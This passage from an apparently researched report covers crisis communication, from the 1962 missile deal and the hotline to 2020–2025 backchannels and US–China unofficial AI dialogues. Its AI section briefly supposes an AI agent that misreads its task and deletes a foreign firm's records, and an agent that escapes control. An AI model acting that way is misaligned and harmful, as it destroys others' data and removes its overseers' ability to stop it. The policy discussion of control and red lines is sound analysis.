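The Kennedy administration denied there had been a deal. Rusk's boast that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the Soviets had blinked became the popular summary, and many Americans concluded that firmness alone had made Khrushchev retreat. Dorn and Pauk add that early histories largely left out Thant, although newspapers had praised him at the time.

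Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his death, disclosed that he and Dobrynin had discussed the Jupiters but said he had refused a bargain. Khrushchev's memoirs stated in 1974 that Kennedy had promised to remove them, and many scholars came to suspect Khrushchev was right. At a Moscow conference in January 1989, Sorensen admitted under pressure from Dobrynin that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the missiles were part of the deal, and that he had cut the passage while editing the book to protect the secret.

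The traditional account also gets the diplomatic technique wrong. In that version, which History News Network recounts, Robert Kennedy had the idea of accepting Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second. Dorn and Pauk credit the suggestion to Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. More importantly, President Kennedy granted the second letter's main demand that same evening. A later president who relied on the traditional story might expect an opponent to drop a demand simply because it was ignored.

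The Scali episode was also distorted. Fursenko and Naftali note that Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision*, an influential 1971 study of how governments make decisions, repeated a garbled version in which Khrushchev himself would have promised to keep offensive weapons out of Cuba.

Peter Kornbluh of the National Security Archive, quoted by Portside, says the cover-up deprived a generation of scholars, officials "and even presidents" of a full understanding of how the crisis ended. It is hard to show that any particular president would have acted differently had he known. Still, for more than twenty-five years the public account suggested that threats had worked without concessions, and officials who kept the secret had reason not to correct the record.

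### The hotline

The slowness of the letters was easier to fix. Dobrynin later recalled that his embassy sent its coded cables through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link for emergencies. They signed the agreement in Geneva, where both were attending an eighteen-nation disarmament conference, and the link opened on 30 August.

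The hotline was a pair of teleprinters that sent typed text, not the red telephone usually shown in films. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated the message. Text gave leaders time to think and avoided the errors of hurried interpreting. Each government also agreed to keep its end working at all times and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. This was meant to prevent delays like the one that held up Feklisov's report in the KGB chairman's office.

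The link first proved useful in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. A crisis line works well for this kind of message, because the Soviets could see the planes but not their purpose.

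A teleprinter in 1962 would have delivered Khrushchev's first letter within an hour or so. He might then have sent his second letter privately too, which would have spared Kennedy the Turkish protest, although Khrushchev may have wanted to make it public. ExComm would still have had to decide which letter to believe, since it spent most of 27 October arguing about texts it already had.

Kennedy would not have sent the Jupiter offer over the hotline either, since his brother would not even keep an unsigned letter about it. The hotline replaced slow official messages, but leaders who wanted to make a deniable offer still needed somebody to deliver it. The hotline also could not prevent false assurances, and Gromyko could have sent his just as easily by teleprinter.

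Some of the people who could have started a war had no part in the backchannel. Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down the U-2 without permission from Moscow. Castro, whom Khrushchev had not consulted about the settlement, refused to let UN inspectors verify that the missiles were leaving, although Washington and Moscow had agreed to inspections. Thant flew to Havana on 30 October to try to persuade him. He returned with a Soviet general's assurance that the dismantling was nearly finished and Castro's promise to return the pilot's body, but Castro still refused inspections.

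## Crisis contacts from 2020 to 2025: answered, refused and relayed

Most records of recent crises are still secret, unlike those of 1962, so the public depends on press statements, testimony and anonymous officials. Even so, four cases from 2020 to 2025 show a good deal about how governments now contact each other, although participants often claim more than outsiders can confirm.

| Contact | Message | Time taken | What followed |
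|---|---|---|---|
| United States to Iran through Switzerland, 3 January 2020 | Do not escalate | Written reply the same evening | Iran fired missiles at bases with American troops five days later |
| Iran to the United States through Switzerland and others, 8 January 2020 | Our retaliation is over | About five minutes to reach the president, by one press account | The United States did not strike back |
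| General Milley to General Li, 30 October 2020 | We will not attack you | Eight days after the order to call | No clash |
| General Milley to General Li, 8 January 2021 | Reassurance again | Eight days after China asked for the call | No clash |
| US defence secretary to Chinese defence minister, 4 February 2023 | Never delivered | China refused the call | Diplomats continued the dispute |
| Pakistan's director of military operations to India's, 10 May 2025 | Both sides stop firing | 85 minutes from the call to the agreed ceasefire | The ceasefire held after violations on the first night |

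### The Swiss channel in January 2020

On 3 January 2020, an American drone in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who ran Iran's military operations abroad. The United States and Iran have had no diplomatic relations since 1980, so Switzerland represents American interests in Tehran as a "protecting power". According to *Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal report (Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon, 2020), the United States sent an encrypted fax to a sealed room in the Swiss embassy as soon as it had confirmed Soleimani's death, urging Iran not to escalate.

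All three governments confirm an exchange took place that day. The Swiss foreign ministry said its chargé d'affaires had handed over an American letter in the morning. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, called it "a foolish message" and said the Swiss diplomat had received a written answer in the evening, according to AFP's *Iran* (2020). The Journal's sources say the ambassador, Markus Leitner, delivered the American message himself. The discrepancy is small, but most of those sources are unnamed, and much of the rest of the story depends on them.

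Neither side has published the letter. Rear-Admiral Ali Fadavi of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on television that the Americans had asked Iran to take its revenge "in proportion". According to a New York Times reconstruction carried by Pulse Uganda, Washington urged Iran not to respond so forcefully that President Trump would feel compelled to go further. Both accounts could describe the same sentence, since a reader could easily take a warning against a large attack as permission for a small one.

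On 4 January Trump threatened on Twitter to hit 52 Iranian targets, including cultural sites. The next day an Iranian deputy foreign minister gave the Swiss ambassador a protest note and compared the threat to the Mongol invasion, as Iran Watch's *Foreign Ministry Summons Swiss Envoy over Trump's Threats* (2020) records. American officials told the Journal that Zarif also sent a more restrained message through the ambassador that day. Iran published its protest, but the restrained message is known only from those officials' account. The Swiss confirmed only that a meeting had taken place and called its contents "confidential", according to Swissinfo's *Trump threats on Twitter spark new summon for Swiss envoy in Iran*.

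Early on 8 January, Iraqi time, Iran fired 16 missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. American officials were still assessing the damage when Iran began sending word through at least three channels that its attack was over. That account comes from one unnamed source in KVIA's *Iran sent 'multiple messages' to US that its attacks were done*, a CNN report, though the Swiss ministry confirmed on the record that "several messages" had passed through its channel. According to Baek's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*, which summarises the New York Times, the Swiss forwarded Iran's fax within two minutes and Trump had it within five. He announced new sanctions that day but no military response.

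The Times credits the message with persuading Trump to stand down. It probably helped, but so did the absence of deaths from the missiles, although more than 100 Americans turned out to have brain injuries. Some American officials believed Iran had missed on purpose, while General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, thought it had been trying to kill. If twenty soldiers had died, the same fax might well have failed to persuade Trump.

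A few hours after the missile attack, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's leaders had already told Washington that they wanted to stop, but the unit was still expecting American retaliation.

### General Milley's calls to Beijing

Milley was also responsible for reassuring China that autumn. In the weeks before the American election of November 2020, Chinese officials and scholars repeatedly said they feared that the Trump administration would start a military crisis to win votes. Milley spoke to General Li Zuocheng of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) on 30 October and again on 8 January 2021.

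The calls became public in September 2021 through *Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. OPB's *Milley defends calls to Chinese as effort to avoid conflict* (2021) reports the book's most damaging claim, that Milley promised to warn Li if the United States was going to attack. Milley told a Senate committee under oath that his message had been "Stay calm, steady, and de-escalate. We are not going to attack you", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Task & Purpose (2021) reports that he told a House committee the next day that he was "not going to tip off any enemy" about an actual plan. Neither government has published a transcript, so outsiders cannot confirm what he said to Li.

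The timing is much better documented. Milley's memorandum to Congress, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, lists the contacts day by day. The two generals used a secure video link between Washington and Beijing, but neither could call the other directly. Milley's staff had to ask the defence attachés at the American embassy in Beijing, who passed the request to a PLA office. He wrote that he had no other means of reaching Li and that arranging a call took "days if not weeks".

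Defence Secretary Mark Esper told Milley on 22 October to contact Li. On 26 October the staff asked for a call, and the generals spoke on 30 October. Lower-ranking officials on the two sides had already held a video conference on 20 October and talks on crisis communication on 28 and 29 October. On 29 October a PLA spokesman said publicly that Esper had assured China the United States planned no military crisis. Milley's call therefore repeated, at a higher level, an assurance Beijing already had. This makes the call less dramatic than the book suggests, though hearing the assurance from several people may have made it easier to believe.

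The PLA asked for the second call on 31 December, offering 8 or 15 January, and the two sides had agreed on the date by 4 January. The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January therefore didn't cause the call, although many people assumed it had. It may have changed what the generals talked about. Milley's timeline ends on 30 January with reports that the PLA was lowering its readiness. By then three weeks had passed since the call and ten days since Joe Biden became president, and the change of president could explain the lower readiness as well as the call could.

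Milley's critics also asked whether he had the authority to give such assurances. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises the president but commands no forces. Milley argued that he was conveying presidential intent, and he told the Senate that he had coordinated both calls with the staffs of Esper and of Christopher Miller, the acting secretary in January, according to Good Morning America (2021). Miller said publicly that he had not authorised the January call. But the memorandum shows that his department had planned it and reviewed Milley's talking points, and that in December Miller had approved a policy that prioritised such contacts. Staff on both sides were in the room, so the calls were not secret, even if Trump did not know about them.

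### The call that China refused

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, after it drifted across much of the United States. Washington said it was a surveillance balloon. China, which had offered a rare expression of "regret", said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course (CNN, 2023).

Immediately after the shooting, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Ratner (2023), a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that China had declined and that such lines of communication are "particularly important in moments like this". China's defence ministry did not dispute the refusal. Its spokesman, Tan Kefei, said the Americans' "irresponsible and erroneous move" had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to The Washington Times (2023).

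Both governments therefore agree on the main facts, which is unusual among these cases. The refusal did little immediate harm because the balloon had carried no crew and the physical confrontation was over. American and Chinese diplomats were still in contact, and the US secretary of state met China's top diplomat in Munich two weeks later. If the fighter had killed a Chinese pilot, the refusal would have been much more dangerous.

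### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan have long had a hotline between their directors general of military operations. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians in Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed a militant group based in Pakistan and struck targets there on 7 May. For four days the two nuclear-armed countries attacked each other with missiles and drones.

The hotline worked on the last day of the fighting. Dawn reported that, according to India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, Pakistan's director had called his Indian counterpart at 3.35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May, and the two had agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. and talk again on 12 May. Instructions then had to reach units on land, at sea and in the air within 85 minutes. Each side was accusing the other of violations within hours, so some units had either not received the instructions or ignored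 them.

The next day India used the same line to complain. Its director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, warned that India would respond "fiercely and punitively" to further violations, according to PTI's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). A hotline can carry a threat as easily as a reassurance, and this threat was probably useful because it let Pakistan know what India would treat as a breach.

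The governments still disagree about who brought about the ceasefire. Trump announced it before either of them did and said the United States had mediated it. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he and Vice-President JD Vance had been in touch with leaders on both sides, Joles and Kuchay (2025) report. Indian officials insisted that a direct military call had produced the agreement, according to Business Today's *India, Pak agree to stop action on all fronts* (2025). Rubio also announced talks on wider issues at a neutral site, whereas Misri mentioned only another call between the two generals.

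Both governments had political reasons for their versions. India has rejected outside mediation over Kashmir for decades, while Pakistan welcomes it because it brings the dispute international attention. In June 2025 the Indian government said Prime Minister Narendra Modi had told Trump there had been no American mediation. That month Pakistan recommended Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize.

The two accounts could both be true. American officials could have pressed Pakistan to stop before Pakistan's director rang his Indian counterpart and the two generals agreed on a time. Rubio's calls would then help explain why Pakistan wanted to talk on 10 May, and the hotline would explain how the armies stopped at the same time. Public evidence supports that both contacts took place but cannot show what would have happened without the American ones.

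### Why nobody picks up

In all four cases the equipment worked, but officials declined or delayed a conversation for political reasons that better equipment would not have addressed.

Either taking or making a call can look like a concession. If Wei had spoken to Austin within hours of the shooting, Beijing might have seemed to treat it as a problem for the two militaries to manage, although it publicly blamed the United States. Indian reports stressed that Pakistan had rung first, and IANS's *India, Pakistan DGMOs talk on hotline for border calmness restoration* reported that India had halted its operation "at Pakistan's request". Pakistan's military spokesman denied on 11 May that his country had ever asked for a ceasefire.

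He said that India had made the request after its first strikes, and that Pakistan had replied it would talk only after retaliating. On the Indian side, Ghai said he had tried to explain the strikes to his counterpart, who turned him away and told him that a severe response was coming. The generals apparently agree that India called and Pakistan refused to talk, but they disagree about the purpose of the call. Three days later, after Pakistan had retaliated, the same two offices reached an agreement. The line had been open throughout, but Pakistan could now talk without seeming to have given in.

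The official at the other end may also lack authority. A Chinese defence minister commands no troops and ranks below the vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that controls the armed forces. Wei could have listened to Austin, but he probably couldn't have promised anything without instructions from above. India and Pakistan had a milder version of this problem on 12 May, when the generals' second conversation began about five hours late. The Week's *'Short, impolite' chat* (2025) reports that Pakistan had wanted to raise topics beyond the officers' "military mandate". This is an Indian account, but the difficulty is plausible, because generals can order their troops to stop firing but can't negotiate about Kashmir.

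Governments also cut off contact to apply pressure. China suspended several kinds of military talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. This pressure works only because the other side values the contact, so a government that keeps saying how badly it wants to talk may make the tactic more effective. But China does not always refuse contact. In December 2020 the PLA stayed away from a meeting on safety at sea, and seventeen days later it asked for a call with Milley. It seems to have wanted contact most when it feared an attack.

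### Do crisis lines encourage risk?

Chinese officials have a more general argument against relying on crisis lines. They say that American warships and aircraft, which regularly operate close to China, may go closer and more often if their commanders know that a phone call can keep a collision from turning into a war. Li Shangfu, who succeeded Wei as defence minister, made the underlying point in June 2023, when he told a security conference in Singapore that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign military ships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace.

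Austin had told the same conference a day earlier that dialogue "is not a reward. It is a necessity." The United States holds that its forces operate where international law allows and would continue to do so without a crisis line, so removing the line would make each encounter more dangerous without reducing the number of encounters.

A short calculation helps separate the two claims. Let *n* be the number of close encounters in a year and *p* the probability that any one of them turns into fighting. The expected number of fights is then *np*. Suppose that a crisis line lowers the probability to *p*′ but that overconfident commanders raise the number of encounters to *n*′. The line makes fighting more likely overall only if

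*n*′ / *n* > *p* / *p*′

If a line halves the danger of each encounter, encounters would have to more than double before China's argument held. A line that people rarely answer might cut the danger by only 5 percent, and an increase in patrols of little more than 5 percent would then cancel the benefit. If commanders patrol more because they trust a line that nobody answers, the line could be worse than having none.

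There is little evidence that American patrols depend on whether crisis lines are open. The patrols continued after China suspended talks in August 2022, when the United States should have become more cautious if China's argument were right. This weakens the strong version of China's claim but is not conclusive, because some lines stayed open and Washington may have had other reasons to keep patrolling.

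The United States wants each encounter to be safer, while China wants fewer encounters and might accept more danger in each if that kept American ships away. The balloon reversed their usual positions, because a Chinese craft was over American territory. But the Pentagon asked to talk only after it had used force, which must have looked to Beijing much like the behaviour that Chinese officials complain about. In 2023, Tan objected only to the "atmosphere" and did not make that argument.

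### What an intermediary adds and costs

Their public insults in January 2020 suggest that Iran and the United States would each have refused a direct call, but accepting an envelope from a Swiss diplomat was easier. Former Swiss ambassadors told Hinshaw and colleagues that the channel works because both sides trust it to deliver messages quickly, confidentially and only to the intended recipients. They also said its messages are always precise and free of emotion, though Zarif's first reply reportedly called the American secretary of state "a bully".

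The Swiss channel also produces a record. A letter that a diplomat hands over on a known date is harder to deny or misquote than a conversation. The Swiss ministry confirmed that an American letter existed, even while Fadavi was giving his own version of it. A record would have been a drawback for a secret concession like the Jupiter offer, but the messages of January 2020 were mostly warnings and assurances.

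Relayed messages take longer when more people have to meet to pass them on. The fax took minutes, but somebody still had to carry the first American message to the Iranian foreign ministry, and the reply came that evening. The chain was longer in May 2026, during a later war between the United States and Iran, when Washington wanted to know whether the Revolutionary Guards supported Iran's negotiators. Axios' *Inside Trump's secret backchannel to Iran's Revolutionary Guard* (2026) reports that a Guards official brought an encrypted phone to the office of Barzani, a Kurdish leader in northern Iraq, so that he could ask the Guards' General Vahidi. Vahidi said he fully supported the negotiators. Barzani told the American official Tulsi Gabbard, who told the White House.

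That answer mattered because a deal is of little use if the armed forces ignore the negotiators who made it. But it reached the White House through two people, either of whom could have made it sound warmer or cooler than it was. Vahidi might also have given the same answer if he had been planning to undermine the talks.

Intermediaries have their own interests. While Swiss diplomats were carrying messages in January 2020, others were asking Washington to let Swiss banks finance exports of food and medicine to Iran, and a former ambassador told the Journal that the role was "good for our interests". Welti (2026), in *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran*, argues that Switzerland is a better go-between than Pakistan, which bombed Iranian territory in January 2024 and had helped the Afghan Taliban against American troops. He has a point about trust, but he is a former Swiss ambassador who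 now runs a geopolitics consultancy. He also claims that the Swiss channel helped contain the 2020 crisis, but admits he "can only assume" what passed through it.

An intermediary may also have to leave its post. Switzerland closed its Tehran embassy on 11 March 2026 because the war had made staying too dangerous, though the Swiss foreign ministry, the FDFA (2026), said it would keep a line of communication open between Washington and Tehran. A small team returned in late April, according to the Swiss government's *Swiss embassy in Tehran to gradually reopen* (2026). During those six weeks, the Swiss could not have delivered a letter by hand to the Iranian foreign ministry, as they did in 2020.

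### How much four cases can prove

None of the four crises became a larger war, but this is only weak evidence that contact prevents escalation, because most crises end without a large war anyway. Suppose that crises like these end that way 90 percent of the time if nobody talks, and 98 percent of the time if messages get through. Messages got through in three of the four cases. The chance that all three would end without a larger war is 73 percent if the messages made no difference and 94 percent if they helped that much, which is only about 1.3 times as likely. The fourth crisis, the balloon dispute, also ended quietly after China had refused to talk.

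The cases are also not a random sample. Three of the four involve the United States, whose officials testify in public and talk to reporters. Diplomats have good reason to tell a journalist when they believe they stopped a war, but they usually keep quiet when their message had no effect. But private warnings do fail. On 3 May 2026 a senior American official privately told Iran about a coming naval operation in the Strait of Hormuz and warned it not to interfere. Iran then attacked US Navy ships, commercial vessels and the United Arab Emirates, according to Axios' *White House gave Iran private message before new Hormuz operation* (2026).

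The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that crisis messages help two sides stop when both already want to. In January 2020 and on 10 May 2025, both sides apparently did, and the messages let them stop at the same moment without having to guess each other's intentions. On 7 May 2025, Pakistan intended to retaliate before stopping, and a working hotline made no difference. The cases give much less support to the idea that a call can persuade a government that still wants to fight, and testing that properly would require both sides' records.

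## Unofficial AI talks between American and Chinese experts

When China refused the Pentagon's call in February 2023, American and Chinese scholars and former officials had been discussing military AI in private for more than three years. These were Track 2 talks, which do not commit either government to anything. Before a crisis, participants can explain what their terms mean, learn which accidents the other side fears, and get to know people they might later want to call. During a crisis, they could pass on a technical explanation or tell their own officials whom to call in the other capital. They could not promise restraint or shut down a system, and they would rarely know what their intelligence agencies knew.

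| Series | Meetings | Participants | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026 | Security scholars, former officials, retired officers | Two parallel glossaries, crisis scenarios, articles |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Five between October 2023 and 2026 | Senior computer scientists and governance experts | Signed public statements |
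| Shaikh Group meetings | Geneva, July and October 2023 | Staff of Western AI companies, Chinese academics | Proposals passed on to wider talks |

### Brookings and Tsinghua

In July 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed a dialogue to the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The center's chair was a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The two institutions held the first round that October. Several participants later described the talks in a public discussion, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

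The American team's leader, Colin Kahl, had been the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden. The Chinese team included two retired senior colonels and a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists the Chinese team's named members and also mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Two professors from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology helped write the Chinese glossary.

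Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, said the teams published nothing about it for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on how it thought AI could fail. He considered the memos among the teams' most useful work, because a government that thinks its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to rush its own systems into service.

The teams also worked through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, wrote each scenario so that either country could have caused the accident. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She found that the scenarios each side proposed showed what it feared most. Such exercises seem a good way to prepare for a real accident, since nobody has to admit to one to discuss it. However, the only accounts of how well they worked come from the participants.

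The glossary began with 64 terms from the Chinese side and 42 from the American side. Each team published its own definitions instead of trying to agree on common ones, and the American team's appeared in August 2024. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams exchanged 20 terms about risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Xiao Qian of CISS said a glossary of nuclear terms had encouraged them. The five permanent members of the Security Council had published it in 2022, after about ten years of difficult discussions.

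### One term with two meanings

The term "loss of control" shows why parallel definitions are useful. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), since extended, defines it as a situation in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also covers a system that fails to operate "in accordance with human-intended objectives". It even includes terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which has little to do with a system failing to follow instructions.

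| Event | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers cannot stop an AI agent | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| An agent pursues the wrong goal, but engineers can stop it | Not loss of control | Loss of control |
| Terrorists learn to make a nerve agent from a chatbot that otherwise works normally | Not loss of control | Loss of control |

If Chinese police discovered the chatbot case and Beijing warned Washington of a "loss of control" incident, an American official who knew only the Brookings definition might start disconnecting networks, believing that nobody could switch the system off. The urgent task would instead be to find the people who had the instructions.

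The opposite mistake could be more dangerous. Suppose an American company's agent misunderstands its task and deletes a Chinese shipping firm's records before engineers stop it. Washington tells Beijing, truthfully by the American definition, that there was no loss of control. An official using the Chinese definition would conclude that somebody had intended the deletion and would mistake the accident for an attack.

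Officials could avoid both mistakes by asking two plain questions: can you stop the system, and is it doing what you wanted? Officials may not use either definition anyway. The American authors say theirs has no official standing. Li Qiang, the law professor who wrote the Chinese entry, found no established definition in Chinese, so he wrote one based partly on a government framework on AI safety.

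Definitions also vary within one country. Under the American glossary, a "catastrophic risk" must threaten to permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. California's SB 53 sets a far lower threshold, so an American official who reported a "catastrophic" risk would need to say how many people were in danger.

### The scientists' statements

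The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together some of the best-known AI researchers. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the dialogues with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. According to Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the dialogues have taken place in Oxford (2023), Beijing and Venice (both 2024), Shanghai (2025) and London (2026).

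These scientists want publicity, which the Brookings and Tsinghua teams avoided at first. After their first meeting, the scientists issued a joint statement with technical and policy recommendations. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a release from CHAI, Russell's research centre, Bengio asks developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach" before training or deploying a system. Russell adds that developers who can't do this shouldn't be allowed to build the system.

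In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. At the Venice meeting that September, they discussed how to enforce such limits. IT-Online lists emergency preparedness as the first of their three proposals. They wanted national AI safety authorities to agree on registering models, reporting incidents and setting "tripwires", warning signs that would require action. This plan is closer to an emergency procedure than most of what governments have agreed for AI, but the scientists could only recommend it.

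In its 2025 statement, the group called on governments and researchers to keep AI under human control, as Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports. The 2026 London declaration again dealt with the possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

Some of the scientists can reach governments directly, as Bengio can through the UN's scientific panel. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who took part in the Venice talks, has headed an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

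### Company staff in Geneva

Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times* revealed the Geneva meetings in January 2024. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on Middle Eastern conflicts, convened the meetings. Google DeepMind did not attend but received a briefing. The Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part.

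A negotiator who was present told Murgia that the White House and officials in Britain and China knew about the talks. The participants discussed technical cooperation and policy proposals, which reportedly contributed to discussions around the Security Council's AI meeting in July 2023 and Britain's AI summit that November. The experts first met in Geneva that July, so they would have had little time to influence the Council meeting. They had longer before the British summit, where China and the United States both signed the declaration, but Murgia does not trace any particular sentence of it to the Geneva talks.

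These talks included some Western companies whose staff would have the technical evidence in an emergency, but no Chinese counterparts. If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped, an OpenAI engineer who had attended the talks in Geneva would know some Chinese professors but might not know anyone who could switch the agent off.

### From the meeting to the government

Before a meeting, experts often ask officials which questions matter to them. Chinese academics usually also need permission to travel. The talks commonly follow a rule that participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. A retired colonel can therefore call an idea acceptable without committing Beijing to it. Each team then briefs its own government, which may ignore the report, ask for more or adopt a phrase from it.

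In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says officials might listen because they have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies" and because governments keep "total deniability". He compares Track 2 with the UN's expert groups on cybersecurity. However, governments choose the members of those groups, which makes the results harder to disown.

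Experts can also influence officials through public debate. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that at Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official AI talks to resume. In May the official *People's Daily* called AI safety a challenge shared by China and the United States, and Trump and Xi then agreed to restart the talks. The newsletter presents such expert views as helping to shape the debate in China, not as government policy.

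According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand in May 2024 for one of an ongoing series of unofficial dialogues. Around the same time, officials from the two countries met elsewhere for their first official talks on AI.

### Did the talks change official policy?

Several official steps followed unofficial talks, but each also has other possible explanations.

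| Official step | What experts had done before | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023: Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI | Four years of Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, two meetings in Geneva | Rapid progress in AI and both governments' wish to calm relations |
| November 2024: Biden and Xi support human control over nuclear decisions | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached the same view by April | A 2022 promise by three Western governments |
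| May 2026: Trump and Xi agree to restart official talks | More rounds and public appeals | A 2025 understanding between the leaders to cooperate on AI |

The nuclear statement is the best evidence that the unofficial talks influenced the two governments. Seven months before the leaders met in Lima, the American team reported in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* a common understanding that humans must control "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". Kahl said his colleagues were proud the two presidents had endorsed the principle, but he did not describe how it had reached the presidents.

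Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and credited the publication of "a common glossary". This is unlikely, because the two teams had agreed on the principle before either glossary appeared, and neither glossary has an entry on nuclear launch decisions. The experts may have helped in a smaller way, by letting American officials know that China might accept such a sentence, but only records from either government could confirm that.

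A Chinese commentary in China-US Focus argues that unofficial talks laid "an important foundation" for official ones. The Biden administration's one official meeting with China on AI suggests that any such foundation was weak. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the results. Officials were unprepared even though experts had spent five years on preparation and the Brookings team had suggested topics shortly before the meeting.

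China's official AI Safety Governance Framework echoes the scientists' statements, warning that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Its first version appeared in September 2024, six months after the scientists proposed their red lines in Beijing. But researchers had been writing about these dangers for more than a decade, so the warning could have come from many sources.

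*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper by members of both Brookings–Tsinghua delegations, contains more specific proposals. Kahl suggests a common classification of AI failures and a standard procedure for contacting the other side when a military AI system does something unintended. He also wants the two governments to agree on ways to verify voices and texts on official channels, so that a fake message cannot pass as real. His Chinese colleague Sun Chenghao wants crisis channels to include technical means of distinguishing a malfunction from an attack. If a later agreement used these details, it would be better evidence of the talks' influence than another general sentence about human control.

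### Objections

Critics point out that private experts have no authority, and Edelman agrees that they "are not the government". Their lack of authority does little harm in a seminar, where people are testing ideas, but in an emergency officials could mistake an idea for an offer, as Kennedy's advisers did in 1962 with an idea that John Scali brought them.

The talks also rely on a small circle of people. People from Tsinghua have taken part in all three series. The Berggruen Institute, an American foundation, has helped fund the Brookings dialogue and hosted the scientists in Venice. Yao signed the first three IDAIS statements, according to the participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Meserole says that repeated meetings and dinners built trust, which helped when the pandemic moved the talks online. Xiao says that more than 20 Chinese experts have contributed to the project,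 even if they don't all attend. A stable group helps in an emergency, when there is little time for introductions. It is less useful for changing policy if sceptical officials never join, because the participants may mainly persuade each other.

The Chinese participants are not independent of the state. Several work for institutions that the government or the military controls, and some of the Americans have recently left government. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), Beijing backs China's main network of AI safety institutions chiefly to gain a place in international discussions, while its immediate priority is economic growth. The Chinese experts will therefore probably express some views because Beijing wants them heard. However, a Chinese professor with no links to the state would have little chance of getting a warning to the leadership. The Chinese experts do not always agree with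 one another. In the 2025 discussion, Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to AI as capable as humans, and Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists firmly believed they would.

AI companies have their own interests, which may include looking responsible or encouraging standards that suit their products. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, reports a survey of experts by four students at the Geneva Graduate Institute. Companies ranked last among the groups the students asked about, largely because of worries about profit and secrecy. The students still want companies involved because nobody else has the technical knowledge, and they recommend inviting the people who build the models instead of policy staff. This is sound advice for an emergency, though a company's lawyers might forbid an engineer to discuss an incident with a Chinese professor.

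Technical exchanges could also help a rival build stronger AI. *Topics for Track IIs*, by the think tank IAPS, suggests limiting these exchanges to safety methods that add little to a system's abilities, such as ways to detect dangerous behavior.

### Contacts during an AI incident

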